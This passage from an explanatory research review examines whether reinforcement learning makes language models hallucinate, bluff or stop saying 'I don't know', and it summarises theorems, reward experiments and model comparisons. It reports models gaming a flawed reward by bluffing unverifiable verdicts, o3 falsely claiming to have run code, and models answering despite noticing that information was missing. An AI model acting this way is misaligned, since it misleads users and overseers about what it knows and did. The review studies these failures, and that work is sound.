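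Li and Ng analyze a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The proofs of their three theorems use a basic policy-gradient method that multiplies each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. Unlike GRPO, this method does not subtract the group's average reward.

Li and Ng begin with the variance of the updates, which is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. When p is small, most samples contribute nothing and an occasional one causes a large jump. They call this variance "extremely high", which is true only relative to the average update. As p falls, the variance itself shrinks toward zero, but its ratio to the square of the average update is (1 − p)/p, which reaches 99 when p is 1%. The result supports the claim that learning from rare successes is noisy, but noise alone doesn't favor false statements over abstentions.

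Li and Ng's next theorem is that a model must keep exploring varied responses to find a rare correct answer, so the entropy of its output (how spread out its responses are) must stay above some minimum. They argue that this raises the risk of hallucination. However, they assume that the model keeps a minimum probability on every unexplored response. That may be necessary for finding the correct answer, but the reward doesn't enforce it, and the theorem doesn't establish that the model's responses remain as varied after training.

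The last theorem describes a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Its reward is always 0, so the gradient is zero and training does not change the model. The gradient is also zero for a GRPO group with no correct answer. This explains how an error could survive RL, but not how RL would create one. By the same argument, a model that always abstained would keep abstaining. None of the theorems includes abstention as a separate option, so they do not explain why RL would teach a model to guess instead.

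Li and Ng's proposed remedy tests the hypothesis about faulty steps more directly. It uses another model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from Wikipedia. If a sentence contradicts the evidence but the final answer is correct, the method reverses the sentence's advantage from positive to negative. It also reverses the advantage from negative to positive when the evidence supports a sentence but the final answer is wrong.

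The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with checks on individual reasoning steps and another with ordinary GRPO and an answer-only reward, using the same mixture of math problems and factual questions for both. The reasoning from the model with step checks was more factual and similar in length, and that model was better at telling true answers from false ones. Feedback on individual steps can therefore reduce false statements, but this comparison doesn't show that the answer-only reward made the model worse than it was before training.

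### Paying for a claim that no test can confirm

A model may also learn to bluff if it is rewarded for claims that are not checked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built rewards with this flaw and tried to predict, from measurements made before RL, whether a model would learn to exploit it.

In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a short Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program can check the counterexample. The model can also answer CORRECT, but no set of tests can fully confirm this, because the function may still fail on some other input. The model receives a reward of b for any CORRECT verdict, r for a valid counterexample and 0 for an invalid one. A model that bluffs by answering CORRECT on a buggy function therefore always receives b.

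If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average. In a group of n rollouts with k bluffs and n − k attempts, the expected advantages before any division by the standard deviation are

- for a bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- for an attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Every group that contains both favors the attempt if pr is greater than b and the bluff if pr is smaller, so the baseline prediction is that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1. For the Qwen coding model in the study, with p = 0.735 and b = 0.3, r must be above about 0.41.

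Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on three kinds of task. For the code task, they used one Qwen and one Phi model and introduced a single bug into half of the functions. The reward didn't use the hidden tests that could have exposed these bugs, so each bug represented one that ordinary tests would miss.

In the main task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model received facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and had to say whether a goal follows from them. It could support DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both, but the researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for DERIVABLE without a valid proof, to imitate the unconfirmed CORRECT. A problem's "depth" is the number of levels in its proof. In some conditions, the model first went through extra RL that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. This step, which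 the researchers call sharpening, raised p.

The remaining task was grade-school math with the option to answer "I don't know". Unlike in the other tasks, "honest" here means giving an answer, and abstaining is the option that always earns the same reward.

A run "survived" if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items at the end, and "collapsed" if it did so on at most 20%. The table shows the closest values of pr/b at which every run collapsed or every run survived.

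| Task and starting model | p before RL | All runs collapsed at pr/b | All runs survived at pr/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Grade-school math | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

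No run above 1 ended in collapse. The exact threshold is less certain, especially for code, where the gap between the two values is wide. Many entries rest on a single run, including all those for code. The models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps, so the threshold may not hold for a much larger model or a longer run.

The sharpening runs used RL without rewarding unsupported verdicts, and the models gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the relevant items throughout. In this task, RL with a sound checker taught bluffing only when it also gave enough reward for unchecked claims.

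The model may also have kept its ability to tell derivable from underivable problems after it began to bluff. Before RL, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the two using the model's internal activations. In the depth-2 models that collapsed, the same probe still ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. The distinction was therefore still present in the activations, but the probe can't show whether the model used it.

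o3's claims to have run code resemble these bluffs, but the payoff comparison applies to them only if some part of o3's reward gave credit for the claim or for answers that included it.

### Why the same expected reward can have different results

Practice can improve p, which the baseline treats as fixed. To measure the effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared their checker with a "lottery" that gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the model's supporting evidence was valid. The average reward was therefore the same under both at the start, but only the checker rewarded the model for improving its evidence.

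On the depth-2 Datalog task at pr/b = 0.95, just below the threshold, the researchers ran four seeds with each reward. Under the checker, the share of honest verdicts fell from about 99% to 6–48%, then recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps. Under the lottery, all four runs ended at about 1% or less. The model's success rate under the checker had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, enough to lift the current value of pr/b above 1. The race in the title is whether the attempts become good enough before the model stops making them.

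Nine pairs of runs below the threshold differed only in the reward. Five of the runs with the checker survived and two were undecided, while all nine with the lottery collapsed. This is direct evidence that, on this task, the reward determined whether the model learned to bluff. It also shows that the expected payoff at the start of training is not enough to predict the result.

A rising success rate could mean that the model had stopped attempting the harder problems. The researchers checked this by looking up how the starting model had done on the problems the trained models still attempted. Of the 12-point rise in validity at pr/b = 0.95, about 1 point came from attempting easier problems and about 11 came from better attempts.

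The researchers also fitted a mathematical model of the race and recorded its predictions for the depth-3 task at pr/b = 0.92 before those runs had finished. The model predicted that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker recovered, though they ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts. The three lottery runs ended with 0.2% or less.

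This suggests that developers can train with a reward that would otherwise produce bluffing if they start with a high reward for checked evidence and lower it once the model's success rate has improved. When Bottman and Oblomkov used sharpening as the high-reward phase on the depth-3 task, the model ended training with 78% to 82% honest verdicts in three runs. Without that phase, the model ended with 20% to 47% under the same final rewards.

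### Spillover between questions

The baseline also leaves out the programs that are correct. For these programs, answering CORRECT earns b and answering BUGGY earns nothing. Training on them makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT, and some of that change carries over to buggy programs.

Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this effect. An update is expected to increase honesty on buggy programs only if

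p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b)

W_t measures how undecided the model still is on buggy programs, and W_o how undecided it is on correct ones. Each program adds h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY, so a program adds most when h is one half and nothing when the model always gives the same verdict. The success rate p̃ gives more weight to the buggy programs on which the model is undecided. c is how much less reward the model gets for the wrong verdict on a correct program than for the right one, and on the code task it equals b. s measures how strongly an update on a correct program changes the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program.

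The researchers estimated s from the models' gradients before RL and found 0.89 for the Qwen coder and 0.99 for Phi, which means that training on a correct program would move the verdict on buggy programs almost as much as training on another buggy program. This puts 1 + κ at about 2.1 for both models, in terms of the ordinary p. As training settles the verdicts on correct programs, W_o shrinks and κ falls with it.

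A run whose pr/b starts between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore get worse before it improves. At pr/b = 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0%, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200. On Datalog, where the spillover faded within about 18 steps, the drop at pr/b = 1.07 and 1.25 was much smaller, from 99% to between 84% and 94%.

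To test this explanation, the researchers trained the coder at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, which removes κ. At step 10 it labeled 92% of buggy programs as buggy, compared with 26% in the run that included correct programs. But by step 30 it also labeled every correct program as buggy. This was a single run, but its results matched both effects the formula predicts.

Extra reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point, because training on buggy programs can also spill over in the opposite direction and make the code models call correct programs buggy. The researchers calculated that this would start above a pr/b of about 2.2. At 2, the models still recognized 79% and 78% of correct programs at the end of training, close to their starting rates of 80% and 74%. At 3, they recognized only 45% and 52%.

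In these results, updates on some items measurably changed the model's answers on others, which is the kind of generalization the guessing argument depends on. However, all the items came from the same task and used the same two verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which RL updates for different tasks could be nearly orthogonal, so that training on one task had little effect on the other. Strong spillover between two sets of Python functions is therefore weak evidence that math training will change how a model answers questions about birthdays.

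The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. DeepSeek's version divides advantages by the standard deviation, but these experiments did not. The researchers calculate that dividing would move the threshold on the depth-2 Datalog task from a pr/b of about 1 to 0.77, but they did not train a model to check. They also cite Che and colleagues, who found that division can undo an error penalty when few rollouts contain an answer. If the group of eight has one answer and seven abstentions, for example, a correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. In such groups, training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

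### When the safe option is "I don't know"

The grade-school math runs used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and puts the problem in the same form as the code task, where "I don't know" always earns b = λ and a correct answer earns r = 1 + λ. The threshold is λ = p/(1 − p), which matches OpenAI's formula when t equals the model's accuracy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in this test, the threshold penalty is 2.34.

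With penalties below this value, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of test problems after training, compared with 2% before. These runs provide little evidence about whether RL removes abstention, because the model rarely abstained to begin with. At four times the threshold penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems in both runs, including problems it had solved in all eight attempts before RL.

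The model also did not apply the threshold to each question separately, as the guess-or-abstain calculation assumes it would. Under the low penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its chance of success had been too low for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. It came closest to separating problems by its chance of success at a penalty 25% above the threshold, where it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before RL and on 1% of the rest.

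## Comparisons between related models and between training stages

The reward experiments described so far used small models and narrow tasks. Comparisons of released models cover larger systems and ordinary factual questions, but their results conflict. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answers more factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3 in one study and gives fewer truthful answers in another.

### Twelve model pairs on factual questions

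Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which its creators chose to be hard for GPT-4. The team used 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, which is easier, and left out the Wikipedia excerpts that normally come with them, so the models had to answer from memory. Qwen3-32B, one of the models compared, judged whether each answer was correct.

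In the table, each arrow runs from the comparison model's percentage of correct answers to the reasoning model's.

| Training | Comparison model | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
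| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
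| Distillation | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had supervised fine-tuning followed by RL scored higher on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. All three models trained with RL alone lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and two of them also lost accuracy on SimpleQA. Every distilled model averaged lower across the two tests, although two gained slightly on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning followed by RL generally reduces hallucination, while either method alone tends to increase it.

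R1 scored 4.7 points higher than V3 on SimpleQA, but this is a gain in accuracy, which doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. R1 could also have given more false answers than V3, just as o3 gave both more correct and more wrong answers than o1 on PersonQA.

Some responses that count as wrong give no final answer. When asked what a television character said about fear, for example, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating versions of an invented quotation. On TriviaQA, the judge found that 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses repeated the same flawed reasoning, compared with 5.8% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. DeepMath-Zero gave these repetitive responses to about 10% of all the questions it received, so repetition can explain at most half of its 20-point drop.

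Large-scale forgetting does not obviously explain the rest. On average, RL changed DeepMath-Zero's weights nearly 300 times less than training changed those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose accuracy rose. Small changes to weights can still have large effects on behavior, so the knowledge may have survived while the model became worse at retrieving it or stating an answer.

### How closely the pairs match

The comparisons that show declines after RL alone use better-matched pairs of models than those that show gains. Yao and colleagues compared each of the three RL-only models with the model its RL run started from.

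Of the four models that improved, only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its actual base model. That difference includes the effects of everything the developer did after pretraining, and the gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA is small enough to be chance. The team compared GLM-4-Z1-9B with a chat model because its base model is unreleased, and R1 with the chat model V3 because DeepSeek-V3-Base was too expensive to run. R1's gain could also come from the factual questions in its fine-tuning data.

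The Qwen3-32B comparison tests one model with reasoning switched on and off, so training is the same in both conditions. The gain with reasoning on suggests that reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts. The comparison does not show whether the training that produced the model made its answers more or less reliable.

DeepSeek's own results also show that RL without supervised training does not always lower accuracy, since R1-Zero scored about 10 points higher on SimpleQA than its base model after such training. R1-Zero is far larger than the RL-only models in the table, and DeepSeek trained it on a different mixture of problems. Either difference might explain the improvement.

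DAPO-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the table both come from Qwen2.5-32B, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RL, lost more accuracy on both tests. This may not mean that RL does more damage than distillation, because the training data also differed. DeepSeek's distillation data included writing and factual questions as well as reasoning.

### Lower truthfulness in some of the same models

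Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with related non-reasoning models and found a higher hallucination rate in the reasoning model of every pair. Two of the reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with large-scale RL, and the other four were distilled from R1.

The evaluation used three tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 model predicts whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA is the same kind of test in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the part of HaluEval that was used, the tested model has to pick the correct one of two candidate answers to a question.

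The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA and HalluQA and of correct choices on HaluEval. The last row, for two OpenAI models, is not one of the six pairs.

| Comparison model | Reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
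| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The OpenAI models are an exception to the general finding, since o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. This shows that a model trained with large-scale RL on reasoning doesn't necessarily score worse than an ordinary chat model, although these two aren't a matched pair either.

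Some of the HaluEval scores are hard to interpret. Picking one of two answers at random would score 50%, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and the ordinary Qwen model scored 38.4%. A model can score far below 50% only if it systematically favors the wrong answer or often fails to make a usable choice. If Li and Ng counted unusable responses as false judgments, part of the gap reflects a failure to follow the required format.

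The choice of comparison models may also widen the gap for the distilled models. Li and Ng compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, but Yao and colleagues list the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the distilled model's starting point. The distilled model never received the repeated rounds of supervised and preference training that Meta gave the Instruct version.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with their own RL method, which checks reasoning steps against Wikipedia, using 8,000 math problems and 2,000 factual questions and no prior supervised stage. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. RL without prior supervised training can therefore improve these scores when the training covers factual questions and rewards supported statements.

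### Why R1 improves in one study and declines in the other

The two studies broadly agree that distilled models do worse, but they disagree about R1. Since both compare R1 with V3, the disagreement must come from the tests or the way each team ran them rather than from the choice of models.

One possible explanation is that R1 abstains less often than V3, which could lead it to answer more SimpleQA questions correctly and also make more false statements on TruthfulQA. Answering "I don't know" counts as a failure for accuracy but need not lower a truthfulness score, because it is not a false statement. Separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions would test this explanation, but neither study's main scores provide them.

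That explanation doesn't cover HaluEval, where the model has to choose one of two answers. Choosing between two plausible answers is a different task from recalling a fact, and long reasoning might help with one and hurt the other. Long reasoning might also lead a model to abandon a correct initial answer, which would fit Li and Ng's finding that most of R1's HaluEval errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

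Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a review of 312 papers and company reports, that the amount of detail in an answer also matters. A paragraph contains more claims that can be wrong than a name or a date does. They cite tests with long answers in which R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than selected other models. This is compatible with R1's higher accuracy on short questions.

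### Opposite rankings of the same training methods

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse ranking of training methods for models that take images as well as text. The team tested eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 or 7 billion parameters. All eight hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-VL itself on five tests of visual perception. A typical error was to count three people in a picture of four. The team also compared training methods on four tests. Qwen2.5-VL did best, models trained with RL alone came second, and models given supervised training before RL did worst.

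The ranking is based on few models. In a further test by Liu and colleagues, using 500 perception questions they assembled, four 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL alone scored between 60.3% and 63.3%, and two with both kinds of training scored 55.7% and 59.2%. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the only one with both kinds of training scored 50.6%, between the two trained with RL alone (48.7% and 52.8%). With 500 questions, differences of 3 or 4 points between individual models could be due to chance.

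Liu and colleagues suggest that supervised training teaches the model to imitate rigid reasoning patterns, which produce redundant steps. On the perception questions, the 7-billion-parameter models trained with both supervised training and RL wrote more, averaging 163 and 188 tokens, compared with 90 to 140 for those trained with RL alone. The team also found that reasoning models placed less attention weight on the image than Qwen2.5-VL did, and that this weight fell further as the reasoning grew longer. A model uses attention weights to combine information from different parts of its input.

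To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of training, the team altered the internal activations of individual models to make their reasoning longer or shorter. Accuracy usually rose with length up to a point and then fell, and it peaked at shorter lengths on perception questions than on math questions. Models also did worse when their reasoning section was left empty. These results make length a plausible cause of some visual errors. Trivia questions, however, have no image for the model to lose track of, so longer reasoning could harm perception while still helping a model recall facts.

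Yao and colleagues attribute the opposite ranking to the instability of RL without a supervised stage. Both explanations are plausible, but the two groups proposed them after seeing their results, and neither group trained models to test its explanation. Liu and colleagues describe their findings about training data as observational.

The groups differ in more than their training method. In Yao and colleagues' study, the models with both kinds of training are mostly flagship products, whose developers also trained them for general use, while the RL-only models are research models or intermediate versions. In the image study, the amount of training data ranged from 6,000 examples for one RL-only model to 157,000 for a model with both kinds of training.

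Yu and colleagues make this objection in general terms. A label such as "RL only" describes a whole recipe of data, rewards and optimization and doesn't identify the part responsible. They propose a stricter test. A training change counts as improving reasoning at the expense of factual reliability only if

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

ΔR and ΔF are the changes in reasoning ability and factual reliability relative to a control. δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, and researchers must choose them before the test. The comparison must also be matched and the results statistically clear.

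None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues checked met this standard. They stress that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless. Their standard is also narrower than the question of whether reasoning RL increases hallucination, because a run that made a model less factual without improving its reasoning would fail it, even in a perfectly controlled experiment.

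### Abstention on unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench directly measures whether a model declines to answer when it should, which an accuracy score does not show. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern events after the model's training, are unclear about what the user wants, or leave out necessary information.

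AbstentionBench's best-known result is that "reasoning fine-tuning" lowers abstention by 24% on average. The figure comes from two models and matches their average drop in percentage points. On questions that called for abstention, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained 46% of the time, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 abstained 43% of the time, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The relative declines are 30% and 39%.

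Neither model was itself trained with reasoning RL. The first was distilled from R1, and the second, s1.1, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on written reasoning traces. The 24-point drop is therefore evidence about supervised training on reasoning traces, not direct evidence about RL. A distilled model might abstain less because RL made its teacher abstain less, but testing that would require measuring the teacher before and after its RL.

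OpenAI's o1, which was trained with large-scale RL, abstained on 66% of the relevant questions, the same share as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 3 percentage points below GPT-4o. This shows that a reasoning model can abstain about as often as ordinary chat models, but it doesn't measure the effect of RL, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how o1 and GPT-4o are related.

The distilled models often identified the problem in their reasoning and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the description of a sliding ladder from one test item, leaving only a question about its speed and four options. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the question gave no length for the ladder, tried several lengths, and then chose an option. Both models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

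The test procedure may have contributed to this. After s1.1 finished reasoning or reached its reasoning limit, the researchers inserted "Final Answer:" before its response. Those words may encourage a definite answer, and the ordinary Qwen model did not receive them. Testing Qwen with the same words would show how much of the gap they account for.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit improved accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention either stayed the same or got worse. Because the weights didn't change, this part of the effect comes from the length of the reasoning rather than further training. o1 showed no clear trend across its three effort settings.

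The judge's 88% accuracy was measured on half of the 300 responses that the researchers had labeled by hand. All 300 came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so its accuracy on reasoning models' answers is less certain. Ordinary judging errors are unlikely to produce gaps of 20 and 28 points, but they could matter for much smaller gaps.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

In the same study, Kirichenko and colleagues tested RL more directly by running AbstentionBench on the Tülu 3 models released after each stage of training, at two sizes. In the table, "abstained" is the average share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and "correct" is its average accuracy on answerable ones.

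| Model after | 8B, abstained | 8B, correct | 70B, abstained | 70B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

The RLVR stage trained the models on math problems and on instructions that a program can check. Abstention fell by 2 percentage points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. The published averages are rounded, so the actual declines could be 1 to 3 points and 0 to 2 points, respectively.

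Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation and suggest that a clear-cut reward distorts how models handle uncertainty. The results only weakly support this idea. The researchers sampled responses with a single fixed random seed and reported averages without margins of error. They also tested only one RLVR model at each size, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Even if the decline is real, its cause is uncertain. Tülu's training data includes questions from the training portion of CoCoNot, and AbstentionBench includes that dataset's other questions. The earlier stages may therefore have taught the models to abstain on questions much like those in the test, and further training on almost anything else could undo some of that learning. Only a control trained equally long on other tasks could distinguish this forgetting from an effect of the reward.

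The 8-billion-parameter model showed a larger loss before any RL. Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced its abstention on questions with missing context, although it improved abstention on most other kinds of question. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few questions with missing context. If so, a model can learn to answer unanswerable questions from the examples it imitates, without any reward for guessing.

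The small effect of RLVR in Tülu 3 doesn't rule out a larger one in other models. RLVR raised average accuracy by 1 point in the smaller Tülu 3 model and not measurably in the larger one, so it may have changed both models little. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, DeepMath-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B would provide a stronger test, because each differs from an available base model by one RL run and their accuracy on factual questions changed much more. Running AbstentionBench on those three pairs would show whether abstention also fell.

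## Experiments on math training and unanswerable questions

Comparisons of released models do not settle whether RL on math makes a model less willing to say "I don't know". Several groups have tested this by training models themselves, changing the problems or the reward while keeping most of the training the same. In two of these studies, a right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention. Adding unanswerable problems, or treating "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer, made models abstain again, sometimes too often.

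### Abstention after ordinary math training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The training data were about 40,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition math questions with known answers. Every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" never earned a reward on these problems.

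The team then measured abstention on three sets of questions that have no answer. UMWP consists of math word problems, and SelfAware of factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. For the third set, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), the team had OpenAI's o3-mini alter DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways: deleting a necessary fact, making a fact vague, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about something not mentioned in the problem, or removing the question itself. In one original problem, the solver has to find which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, given the average of the rest. Without the starting number, more than one answer fits. A model with ordinary math training assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

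On all three tests, all four models abstained less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of UMWP questions before training and 8% after. After training, the three larger models abstained on at most 9% of the questions in each test. Shi and colleagues call this decline the "hallucination tax", because the models made up answers instead.

The drop on math questions is expected from the reward, since every prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. The drop on SelfAware is more informative about generalization, since the training included no factual questions. A habit learned on math problems carried over to questions about the world, as it must if the guessing argument is right. But the carry-over may be narrower than it looks, because the test used the same phrase and answer box as the training. Only that exact phrase counted, so a model that explained in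 other words why a question has no answer would have failed.

There was also no copy trained equally long on another task, so the effect may not be specific to math.

### Adding unanswerable problems

In further runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. The reward on these was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer, and the reward on the remaining problems stayed the same. Each arrow in the table compares two copies of the same model, going from the one with ordinary training to the one trained with 10% unanswerable problems. The first three columns give abstention rates, and the last gives the average of the published accuracies on five math benchmarks.

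| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |

After training, the three larger models abstained on at least 70% of the questions in every test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of UMWP questions, compared with 30% before any RL. Math accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average. The three Qwen models lost no accuracy on MATH-500, and their largest losses, of 7 to 10 points, were on a test with only 40 problems.

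The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely learned to abstain on math questions until at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, at which point its average abstention rate reached about 90%. One likely reason is that RL can only reinforce responses the model already produces, and a model that almost never writes "I don't know" is rarely rewarded for it. For the larger models, replacing 1% of the problems with unanswerable ones had little effect, but replacing 50% lowered average math accuracy from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

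Two of the researchers checked a random sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged 87% of the alterations valid. If an altered problem is still solvable, training rewards the model for abstaining on a question it could have answered. Invalid alterations affect the training data more than the test, since people had verified all 246 problems in the SUM test set.

A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% on all three tests, so high abstention on unanswerable questions doesn't show that a model abstains selectively. The small drop in math accuracy rules out constant abstention on math. But Shi and colleagues tested no answerable factual questions, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% on SelfAware could mean that it can identify unanswerable questions or that it stopped answering factual questions altogether.

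The results also give little support to the claim that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. The reward taught them to recognize that the added problems have no answer, which is different from recognizing that they don't know the answer to an answerable question, such as when a stranger was born.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave further RL to Qwen3-4B and to MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi. The training mixture included trivia questions and math problems, and a quarter of the math problems were unanswerable. For short answers, the reward was 1 if correct, 0.1 for "I don't know", 0 if wrong and −0.2 if the format was unusable.

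When the training also scored a summary of the model's reasoning, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on SUM rose from 6% to 74%. On TriviaQA, its correct answers rose from 34% to 45% and its wrong answers fell from 66% to 29%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 71% to 13% and correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model therefore still answered factual questions, and most of the answers it withheld on SimpleQA would have been wrong.

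The study can't show how much of this came from the unanswerable math problems. The training mixture also contained TriviaQA's own training questions and tasks with long answers that a language model checked against documents, and the main results compare the trained models only with the same models before this training.

In both studies, the models learned to abstain quickly. MiMo's wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, and most of its gain in correct answers came later. In Shi and colleagues' runs, the two instruction-following models often reached their final abstention level within 50 steps.

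### Changing the reward on the same questions

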